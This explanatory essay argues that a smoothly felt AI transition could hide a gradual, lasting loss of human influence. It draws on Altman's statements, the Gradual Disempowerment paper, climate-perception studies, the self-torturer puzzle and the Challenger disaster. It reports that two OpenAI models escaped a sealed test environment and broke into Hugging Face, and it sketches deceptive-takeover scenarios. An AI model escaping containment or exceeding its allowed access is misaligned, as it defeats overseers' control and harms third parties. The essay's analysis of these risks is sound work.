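# When the AI transition feels gradual: how smooth change could lead to gradual disempowerment

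## The prediction of a gradual transition and why it might worry us

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a short essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. It is about what it will be like to live through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and starts improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Altman kept the word but described a much less dramatic experience, writing that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

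His main reason is that people get used to things. People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph or a small computer program soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel or create a whole company. As he puts it, "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He thinks people can adapt to almost anything. He expects whole classes of jobs to go, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that it can try policies it could never seriously consider before, and a new social contract to arrive piecemeal. He adds that exponential growth looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. As a check, he asks readers to compare how something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

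Altman still expects the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time in some very important ways, and he says that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big". His prediction is about how the change feels, and it can feel calm however large it is. Felt continuity is a name for this experience of large change as normal and manageable.

In July 2026 Altman went further, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares Altman's view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the term in 2005 and expected an unmistakable break. In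 Altman's version the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life looks ordinary, so people may find it hard to recognise. Other heads of AI companies disagree about the term. According to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia has dismissed such talk as invention.

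Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, apply Vinge's definition and conclude that Altman is wrong. Today's models cannot change their own weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. They also deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass people. These are decent objections to the word "singularity", although what counts as "improving itself" is less clear than the definition suggests, since (as Riemer and Peter grant) models already write training data and code for AI development. The objections largely don't address the worry about gradual change, which only requires AI systems to take over more and more of the work and decisions. They could do that without ever rewriting themselves.

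### Four meanings of "gradual"

People who take comfort from the word "gradual" may mean any of four things. Capabilities may rise smoothly. AI may spread slowly through firms, schools and governments. Daily life may feel normal. Or mistakes may stay correctable, so that people can undo one step before taking the next. All four appear in Altman's essay, where progress is one smooth curve, people and machines merge slowly, the experience is manageable, and society will make plenty of mistakes but will "learn and adapt quickly". In practice, some of these can easily hold while others fail.

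AI can improve smoothly and still spread very suddenly. Altman describes technical progress as a single curve with no jumps. Yet in October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, less than three years after its release (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

AI can also spread slowly through the economy while its capabilities advance quickly. Altman expected rapid disruption after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and later admitted that he had been wrong. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He considers that inertia "probably a good feature of human society", the Washington Examiner (2026) reported. But six months earlier, he had said the coming takeoff would be faster than he originally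 thought and called it "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

Daily life can feel normal while people lose the ability to correct things. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview from October 2026, Altman recalls an outage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at OpenAI itself. His interviewer joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way", Altman replied, but the outage made people wonder, "what if you couldn't?" Nobody at OpenAI had lost the skill, but the anecdote illustrates how the loss would happen, because work would feel ordinary until the tool stopped.

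People can also correct mistakes in the middle of an upheaval. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman describes how schools reacted to ChatGPT. It came out on 30 November 2022, some school districts had banned it by 7 December, and more followed within a week. By mid-January, principals and superintendents were calling the bans a huge mistake. Altman has an obvious stake in this version of events, and some teachers would tell it differently. But if he is right that the bans were a mistake, the mistake lasted about six weeks, during a period that felt like a crisis.

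Gradual change is comforting mostly because people can correct mistakes along the way. Altman appeals to something like this ability when he defends releasing AI systems in stages so that society has time to adapt, as he did in CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). But *The Gentle Singularity* mostly predicts that the transition will feel gradual. The worry is that it could feel gradual even if people were losing the ability to correct mistakes.

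### Losing influence without a takeover

Apart from work on deliberate misuse, most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns abrupt takeover, in which humans suddenly lose control to AI systems. In the typical scenario, a system with its own goals deceives its makers until it is strong enough to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that doesn't require such a system. Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps, without any AI seizing power.

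Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people stay safe and even prosperous but have less and less influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that booms by every usual measure, with people living on investments or a state income while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could last indefinitely or become absolute.

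Both begin with delegation, which is handing a task or decision to an AI system. Delegation is not sinister in itself. Altman told an infrastructure summit that he will increasingly have to rely on AI for parts of his own job, because no human chief executive can talk to every employee and customer or sit in every meeting (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Oversight keeps delegation safe. It means that people check what AI systems do and have the knowledge, time and power to stop or correct it. All of these conditions matter, so a manager who approves forty decisions an hour that she cannot follow is not overseeing them.

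People might also count on a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt them to act in time. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Altman forecasts a gentle transition but does not treat that forecast as proof that things will go well, and he has given one of the plainer statements of the slow scenario. He told Cowen that most thinkers on AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about an AI that "wakes up" and takes over on purpose, and that a neglected possibility scares him more, which is that models "accidentally take over the world". His example was a single model that the whole world talks to and that subtly changes what people believe, with no intention behind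 it. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him on a related case, in which AI becomes so ingrained in society that people must rely on systems they cannot understand, and society veers off in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from a calm transition to a lasting loss has five premises:

1. People judge how much has changed against a recent baseline, so a large change that takes years feels small at every point along the way.
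2. Each relaxed check, and each handover of a task or decision to an AI system, is reasonable on its own for whoever makes it.
3. The handovers accumulate, and people find the accumulated whole much harder to reverse than any one of its parts.
4. Institutions serve people largely because they depend on people, and those that stop needing people will, over time, stop serving them.
5. No single event marks the point at which people have lost their influence.

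If all five are true, people could permanently lose their influence without any single day feeling like a turning point.

A baseline is the past state against which a person or institution judges whether something has changed. The idea that baselines move is close to Altman's own view, and his best example is about children. He says in the Cheeky Pint interview that an 8- or 10-year-old can now make a complete video game with AI and will never find this astonishing, because such children have always expected it of a computer. This is only anecdotal evidence.

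"Reasonable on its own" means reasonable given what everyone else is doing. At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman said one adopter had told him that banks that do not adopt AI risk ceasing to exist, because they cannot compete with a new bank that uses AI for everything. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* makes the same point with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The owner likes his workers and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots and sells cheaper hammers, and he must replace his staff or go under, though he has made no mistake. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same logic to oversight, since a firm that insists on strict human checks will be slower than one that does not.

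Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something then goes wrong, no human can fix it. This loss of skill makes widespread automation harder to reverse than automation at a single firm. A firm that has automated only its invoicing can hire a bookkeeper next week, but if every firm did so twenty years ago, there may be no bookkeepers to hire.

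The premise about dependence matters most to the argument and has been tested least. In the CBS News piece, Kulveit says that states need citizens to pay taxes and to fight, and that a state which needs neither is less likely to be democratic. He compares this to oil states, which tend towards authoritarian rule because they do not rely on most of their citizens for revenue. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy before it found oil. A country that automates its economy might keep its institutions in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the role of this dependence is hard to see "because we have never seen its absence", which is also why nobody can yet check the premise directly.

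The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman told the podcast that no single moment on the exponential curve stands out as the tipping point, although he also called the present one of the "decisive" periods. Of the argument's premises, the claim that no event will mark the transition seems the most likely to be contradicted by the news. The Hugging Face break-in had a date and a victim, and journalists around the world covered it. If such events continue, they may clearly mark the loss of control. A defender of the argument can answer that people already associate break-ins with takeover, while handing over hiring, lending or the drafting of laws produces no comparable headline. That seems right for each handover taken separately, but it is less clear that a whole society could hand over all of them without some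 scandal along the way.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two different conclusions can come out of these premises, and people who discuss the subject often slide from one to the other.

The weak claim is that a feeling of continuity should not reassure us. It doesn't assume that people are losing influence, only that life would feel about as normal if they were losing it for good as if they were not. Shifting baselines and the lack of a marking event make this plausible without relying on the more contestable premise about institutions and dependence. The claim is safest for relative disempowerment, where incomes hold up and the shops are full. It becomes weaker as the loss approaches absolute disempowerment, because people notice when they cannot afford food or heating. A critic could therefore challenge the claim by identifying early signs that ordinary people would feel, and showing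 that a real loss of influence would produce them before it was too late.

The strong claim is that felt continuity helps cause the loss of influence. It holds only if people would have acted differently had they sensed the true size of the change, by keeping a check they dropped or refusing a handover they made, and if acting differently would have made enough of a difference. The bank in Altman's story is a problem for this claim. Its managers saw a very large change coming and adopted AI because they were frightened of it. If competition alone drives the loss, people lose just as much influence when they understand what is happening, and the feeling of normality accompanies the loss without causing it.

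Kulveit and colleagues lean towards competition as the explanation. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and mainly answer that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, so resistance in one area fails because of pressure from the others. They allow that apparent prosperity could mask the shift, but a reader can accept nearly everything in their paper and still reject the strong claim.

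Evidence that alarm changes behaviour where steady growth does not would support the strong claim, and there is a little from the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training runs to strengthen its safeguards, and by September Altman was telling Fortune that the company should not train or deploy models without a credible case that people can control them. This suggests that alarm can slow a developer down for a while, though it is only one company's reaction to one shock, of a kind everyone already knew to fear. The strong claim also depends on whether the calm months before the break-in had led anyone at OpenAI to relax a check they would otherwise have kept, which is a separate question.

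## Why people stop noticing steady change

The premise about baselines is a claim about perception, usually illustrated with the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but, if put in cool water that is slowly heated, stays until it dies. In people, the boiling-frog effect is a failure to react to a large change because it comes in small steps.

The boiling frog story is wrong as biology. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz warmed frogs by nearly 4 °C a minute. An intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. Two researchers in the 1870s heated the water much more slowly and reported that intact frogs did stay, but modern biologists reject the story. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed bullfrogs by 0.3 °C a minute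 in a container with a half-open lid. Every fully hydrated frog got out, though fairly late, about 1 °C below the body temperature at which similar frogs could no longer turn themselves over. Some of the severely dehydrated frogs never left.

Fruit flies come closer to the legend of the boiling frog. *Adapting to the Heat* (Cohen, 2016) describes work in Craig Montell's laboratory at UC Santa Barbara, where fly larvae writhed when the temperature rose quickly by 25 °F (about 14 °C), but far fewer reacted when it rose slowly. The larvae sense heat with a protein called TRPA1. Under slow warming, a feedback mechanism turns the protein off about as quickly as heat turns it on. So a nervous system can respond to the speed of a change more than to its size. But findings about larvae or frogs are not evidence of how people judge an economy or a technology.

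### A warming town and a lake that stops freezing

Most of the direct evidence on people comes from climate research, because much of the world experiences climate change as a slow shift in ordinary weather. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people see the same trend differently depending on the kind of record they are shown. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account for general readers. Grace Liu, then a Princeton undergraduate, learned that the lake had stopped freezing reliably and that long-term residents missed skating on it.

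The team recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after dropping people who failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. One group saw the average winter temperature for each year, and the other saw only whether the lake had frozen over. The team built 18 pairs of graphs, and both graphs in a pair had the same correlation with time, from 0.1 (hard to see) to 0.7 (easy to see). This matching is the best feature of the design because neither group saw a stronger trend than the other.

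Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town. The lake group's average was 7.5 and the temperature group's was 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), even though only the temperature group had seen any temperatures. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports a gap on the main question of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest but fairly secure effect. *Graphs that make the frog jump*, SciComm Bites' summary of the published article, gives the same averages as the manuscript.

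The result held up when the team repeated the experiment with 440 new people. It also held in a version with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, so the temperature group can't simply have missed the trend. The team then used real records from five lakes at high risk of losing their ice, and the averages for the 235 participants they kept were 7.8 and 6.7. This last experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of format alone. The team chose the five lakes with the strongest trends in their freezing records but didn't select the local temperature records by trend, so the lake graphs may simply have shown a clearer trend.

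The team ran another experiment to find the reason, asking 392 people whether they saw a point at which the pattern changed markedly. In the lake group 73% said yes, compared with 56% in the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more about the year. The sudden shift was an illusion, because the team had generated the data so that the chance of freezing changed smoothly over the whole period. People who thought they had seen a shift rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.65 compared with 6.7 for everyone else. This is only a correlation, and people who already thought the change was large may have been more likely to report a shift.

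Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a Bayesian model, meaning one that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. For each year, the model computes the probability that a shift happened then:

P(shift in year *i*, given the data) ∝ P(the data, given a shift in year *i*) × P(shift in year *i*)

The model starts with an equal probability that the shift happened in any given year. For the lake, it has one probability of freezing before the shift and another after it. For temperature, it has one average before and another after, with the same variance (the normal scatter from winter to winter) throughout. Across 30 pairs of gradually changing series, the model tended to concentrate its probability on a few years when given lake data and to spread it more evenly when given temperature data, even though neither kind of series contained a shift.

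The difference comes from the variance. If winters average 30 °F and vary by a few degrees, a winter at 32 °F is just a mild one, and so is the next, so ordinary scatter can hide the trend. A yes-or-no record has less room for this because its only parameter is the chance of freezing. When unfrozen winters start to bunch together, the explanation is either luck or a change in that chance. To check this, Liu and colleagues reran the temperature model with a variance 2.6 times smaller than the true one, and its estimate of when a shift had happened became much more certain. However, their model assumes that a shift happened, so it explains why people agree about the year better than it explains why they believe in a shift at all.

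Another possible explanation is that a lost skating season is sadder than a warmer average. The team tested this with 200 people by relabelling the same yes-or-no graph as winters above or below 29 °F. The emotional label made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was clear.

I think most readers would conclude that this evidence supports the boiling-frog effect less than the paper's framing suggests, because the people who saw gradual data were far from indifferent.

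They gave an average of 6.6 out of 10, and more than half of them also saw a sudden shift that wasn't there. The scale has no correct answer, so nobody can say that 6.6 was too low. The experiments do show that the same steady trend looks smaller in a noisy, continuous record than in a yes-or-no one.

### How long unusual weather stays unusual

Participants went through Townsville's eighty winters in about two minutes, whereas people live through real winters one at a time and forget some of them. Liu and colleagues name this as a limit of their study. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the experience of living through a change. The team collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned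 the weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with the temperature and with how much that county's temperature for that week of the year had changed since the 1980s. Because some places had warmed or cooled a lot and others hardly at all, the team could compare people who had lived with a given temperature for years to people for whom it was new.

People post more about weather that is unusual for the place and season, but the extra posts stop if the same weather keeps coming back. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the old normal drew extra posts at first, but no longer did after about five years of such cold. Interest faded even faster in hot, humid places, though Moore and colleagues could estimate this less precisely. They inferred from this pattern that people seem to use the weather of roughly two to eight years ago as their baseline, with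 the most weight on the last two to four years.

People can stop mentioning extreme temperatures while still being bothered by them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped mentioning the heat because they had adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners, by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. Gradual disempowerment would be more worrying if it worked in the same way, because the absence of complaint would not mean that people had adjusted.

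The team also applied the moving baseline to climate projections for this century under high emissions. The projected warming is very large relative to 1981–2010 but barely above zero relative to what people would by then be used to, and on average 26% of years would feel cooler than expected.

Counting posts is a rough way to measure what people think is normal. Someone in Georgia may know that summers have become hotter but find the subject too dull to post about. The team also studied only average temperatures, and they say that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. If the comparison with AI holds, break-ins and scandals may also be harder to get used to than gradual change.

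### A baseline that keeps up

A simple model makes the logic clearer. It is only an illustration, and no one has fitted it to data on how people perceive AI. Suppose that people judge some quantity, such as the amount of work AI systems can do, by comparing it with a fading average of its past. Recent months count most, and the weight on a past month falls to about 37% of its value for every stretch of time *T* that separates it from the present. *T* is the memory time. If the quantity grows exponentially at a constant rate *g*, this average is always the present value divided by 1 + *gT*. So

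present ÷ baseline = 1 + *gT*

The ratio does not depend on the date or the size of the quantity. With a memory time of 12 months, it is about 3.1 for a quantity that doubles every four months (*g* is about 0.173 a month) and about 1.7 for one that doubles every 12 months.

| Doubling time | Present ÷ baseline (*T* = 12 months) | Actual growth after 1 year | Actual growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
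| 4 months | 3.1 | 8 times | 32,768 times |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 2 times | 32 times |

After five years the faster quantity has grown about a thousand times more than the slower one, but it feels less than twice as dramatic. The feeling depends on the growth rate, not the level, so someone who feels a ratio of 3.1 can't tell from it whether this is the first year or the fifth. Altman's observation that exponential growth looks flat in hindsight fits this well, but the model predicts the same calm at every level, including dangerous ones.

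A slowdown would also mislead people. If the doubling time went from 4 months to 12, the ratio would fall most of the way from 3.1 to 1.7 within about a year. People would feel that things were settling down, even though the quantity was still doubling every year from a much higher level.

The weather result follows the same pattern, but with a constant difference instead of a constant ratio. If a region warms by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier, every year seems 0.2 °C warmer than normal, in 2090 as in 2030. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a gap that small.

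The choice of 12 months is arbitrary. With a memory of five years, the ratios would be 11.4 and 4.5, so people would feel much more change, though the amount they felt would still be constant over time. The model also leaves out what people know from sources other than their sense of what is normal, such as old emails, statistics and history books. They can look up what an AI system could do in 2020.

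### Does this carry over to AI?

Altman writes that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to" living with digital intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, considers this clearly false of people worldwide or in the United States, and he doubts it even of Altman's readers. Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living, and he says even he hasn't found time to work out everything the current models can do. He thinks people are used to AI only in the sense that they are "finding ways to mostly ignore it". They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted and don't notice how much more AI can do.

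This mechanism differs from the one in the weather study. People in a hot county can't opt out of the heat, so they get used to something they have experienced, whereas someone who ignores AI hasn't had the experience yet. Mowshowitz agrees that people get used to weird things remarkably quickly, but he attributes much of the present normality to people not using what already exists. He gives the scarcity of AI-driven scams, deepfakes and cybercrime as an example.

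If people are calm because they have got used to AI, the heaviest users should be the calmest, but if people are calm because they aren't paying attention, the heaviest users should be the most unsettled, and everyone else may be shocked when they start to notice. A survey comparing heavy and light users could help separate the two explanations, although people who are enthusiastic about AI presumably use it more to begin with. If Mowshowitz's inattention account is right, the transition is less likely to go on feeling gradual. The present calm would be no more reassuring, though, because people who ignore a change are no better informed about it than people who have got used to it.

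Mowshowitz also disputes Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He writes that some changes are like decapitation, and that nobody adapts to competing with something sufficiently more capable. The weather study suggests a less dramatic version of this objection. Altman's optimism is justified only if people adapt in the sense that a change no longer hurts them, but the evidence on temperature is that people can stop remarking on a change that still hurts them.

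A critic might reply that climate is a poor guide to AI. Climate changes in the background without any announcement, whereas companies launch new versions of AI products with names, dates and advertising, rivals dispute their claims, and people argue about the results every day. On this view, the public is very unlike the frog in the story. Liu's work offers some support for this objection, since people often judge AI progress in yes-or-no terms. For example, a chatbot that couldn't do their tax return last year can do it this year. If yes-or-no records make steady trends look sudden, then smooth progress in AI might feel like a series of jolts.

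This is a good objection, and people probably will notice AI's abilities improving more readily than they notice warmer winters. But people also argue about climate change constantly, and that has not made them good at perceiving it. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect a five-year rise in temperature, and personal beliefs and political affiliation shaped their sense of risk more than the actual temperatures did. Public argument about AI could similarly leave people with strong opinions and a poor sense of how much has changed.

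The other weakness is that daily argument can shorten the memory people use for comparison. Reviewers mostly compare a new AI model with the one before it, which may be only a few months old. In the illustrative model, a quantity that doubles every four months has a ratio of 3.1 when people remember 12 months, but only 1.7 when they remember four. So people who follow AI closely could feel less change than someone who checks on it once a year.

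The comparison with climate seems strongest for changes that have no launch date, such as growth in the share of loan applications that no person reads or the share of a ministry's letters that AI systems draft. These shares rise a little each month, vary between offices, and rarely appear in public records. They are much more like average temperature than a product release, and they are also closer to what gradual disempowerment is about. This is one reason to turn slow trends into yes-or-no thresholds, as Liu and colleagues recommend for climate.

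Even if people did notice, they might not act. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes noticing as a crucial first step but leaves open how it might lead to concrete action. Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's recent temperatures were relative to the shifting baseline, but they call this an initial result, and believing in climate change is not the same as acting on it. The strong claim depends on people acting on what they notice, and none of these studies required anyone to give anything up.

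## How reasonable steps add up to an outcome nobody chose

People who notice every change can still end up somewhere they would never have agreed to go. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this with a thought experiment in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) retells it with a woman called Alice.

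Alice wears a device that passes a constant electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. She first tries out the settings for as long as she likes. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but settings far apart feel very different. After that, she may turn the dial up by one setting each week in exchange for $10,000. She can never turn it back down, and she will live with whatever setting she stops at for the rest of her life.

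At every setting, $10,000 for a change she can't feel looks like an excellent deal, so Alice turns the dial each week. After a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give it all back to return to 0. Nobody has deceived or hurried her, and she knew from the start that more offers would follow.

Alice prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. By that standard Alice is irrational, but Quinn found her preferences quite natural. He thought most people were like her in one way or another, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, which include one more bite of food and one more puff of a cigarette. He advised picking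 an acceptable stopping point and sticking to it, even when one more turn looks better.

### Where Alice goes wrong, if she does

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), reply that neighbouring settings can't all be the same. Suppose Alice tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one in words. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* before attacking it. In their example, she calls one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next setting 4% of the time, and otherwise calls both slightly painful. Because she describes the two ends of the dial differently, differences like this must appear somewhere in between. On this view, Alice should treat a turn as a small increase in expected pain, and stop when that increase matters more to her than the next $10,000.

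Some invented numbers make this advice concrete. Suppose that living at setting *n* is as bad for Alice as losing $20 × *n*², so that setting 1,000 is as bad as losing $20 million. After *n* turns her overall position, in dollars, is

value(*n*) = 10,000*n* − 20*n*²

Her net gain is highest at setting 250. The 250th turn leaves her $20 better off, and the 251st leaves her $20 worse off. The 251st is the first she ought to refuse, but it is very hard to spot because the loss is so small and the turn comes with a payment of $10,000. She stays better off than she was at the start until setting 500, so if she checked only whether she had gained overall, she would still see a gain for nearly five years after she should have stopped. A society that asks only whether life is better than it was before AI could make the same mistake.

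The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers. If each setting has a value to Alice, the gains and losses from the turns add up to the overall change. So if the whole series leaves her worse off, at least one turn must have made her worse off.

Voorhoeve and Binmore agree that Alice has made a mistake. They think the original story contradicts itself, because if setting 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the one before, setting 1,000 must be painless too. Two settings may still feel identical when she compares only those two. In the more realistic version, each turn adds a very slight pain, and they think Alice goes wrong by using a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people tend to ignore the similar respect and decide on the other. Alice finds almost no difference in pain, so she decides on the money without asking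 whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain.

The psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments that people's choices can go in a circle. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt one of his examples, which could describe three job applicants who score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. Someone who chooses by intelligence, but goes by experience when the intelligence scores are only one point apart, will choose the first applicant over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. When Tversky pointed out such circles to his subjects, they typically accepted that they had made a mistake somewhere.

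Alice should consider a range of settings in jumbled order, rather than comparing each setting with the next. For each one, she should ask how much money at setting 0 would be just as good as moving there. She might judge setting 11, which pays $110,000, to be as good as gaining $60,000, and setting 749, which pays $7.49 million, to be as bad as losing $50,000. These figures rank the settings without cycles, so she should aim for the setting with the highest figure.

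Tenenbaum and Raffman think Alice may have made no mistake at any single turn. They point to a smoker who faces a tiny, independent chance of cancer from each cigarette. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure, every choice is identical, and the standard theory seems to allow only smoking every time or never smoking. That seems too strict, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits hardly looks irrational.

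Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the smoker and Alice with someone writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary, and reading one more newspaper article will never stop the author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more will never finish. They call writing the book a vague project, and they think Alice has two such projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. Rationality requires her to succeed at both. It permits her to stop even when one more turn looks better, and it requires her to use that permission before the pain becomes unacceptable, but it doesn't tell her to stop at a particular setting, such as 25 or 26. If she never stops, the whole pattern of her choices is irrational, although no single choice was.

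Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case fails even for the self-torturer. White (2015) argues in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that their answer and the advice to stick to a plan are both incomplete. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that every turn is the best way of satisfying Alice's preferences but denies that this settles what she ought to do.

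The dispute affects how to read the premise that each handover to an AI system is reasonable on its own. If Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, the premise is false, because some handovers are small mistakes that only look reasonable. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the premise can be true of every handover in a disastrous series. The argument for gradual disempowerment holds either way, since it depends only on the people making each decision seeing no good reason to refuse. But the remedy would differ. Better comparisons might prevent mistakes that people make because they compare neighbouring steps, but if no step is a mistake, somebody has to take responsibility for the series as a whole.

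### Watchdogs and jars of pennies

Alice is imaginary, so her case doesn't show whether real people accept gradually what they would refuse all at once. The obvious experiment to cite, from Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), is no longer strong evidence.

In one experiment, 76 people, mostly students, acted as something like auditors. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and approved or rejected each estimate. To approve one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a tenth of the time, at random, the computer checked and fined them $5 if an approved estimate was too far off.

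The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups judged identical estimates from the eleventh round through the sixteenth, and over those six rounds the gradual group approved 52% of the time and the abrupt group 24%.

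In a second experiment, 74 people reviewed estimates for twelve rounds, then made their own for four and were paid only for guesses close to the truth. Many in the gradual group had just approved estimates of $14, but the group's own guesses averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt group. This suggests that the slow rise shifted people's sense of what was in the jar, but only about a quarter of the way to $14. Some in the gradual group may therefore have knowingly approved estimates they thought were too high, as well as being slow to notice the rise.

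Even if taken at face value, the results have problems. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried a one-in-ten risk of losing $5, so a participant who knew the estimate was inflated and cared only about money would still gain slightly, on average, by approving it. Gino and Bazerman added groups without this incentive in a third experiment. In the first experiment, only 26% of the gradual group approved the eleventh estimate, although it had risen by the usual 40 cents, and 61% approved an almost identical estimate one round later. Perhaps the photograph in the eleventh round made the jar look emptier.

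More seriously, Bazerman no longer believes the paper's claims or stands by them. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original results. According to the page, Gino took part in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Her collaborators set up the site after other researchers alleged that she had manipulated data in different papers, which she denies.

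Research on people's own dishonesty is mixed. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) describes how people talk themselves into gradually worse transgressions. But Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four later experiments in which participants were more likely to act corruptly when a large opportunity came all at once rather than gradually. Gino and Bazerman's finding would have been close to direct evidence for the strong claim, that felt continuity helps cause a loss of influence. Without that finding, there is little experimental support.

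### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

A historical case gives better evidence, though of a different kind. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them under pressure to keep to the schedule, as one might assume. She called the problem the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that its own standards once counted as a warning.

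The engineers who designed the joint expected no hot gas to reach the rings. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with one ring partly burned, which by the original standard was a sign of danger. They traced the damage to the putty that shielded the ring from heat, and ran tests suggesting that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than they had found. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

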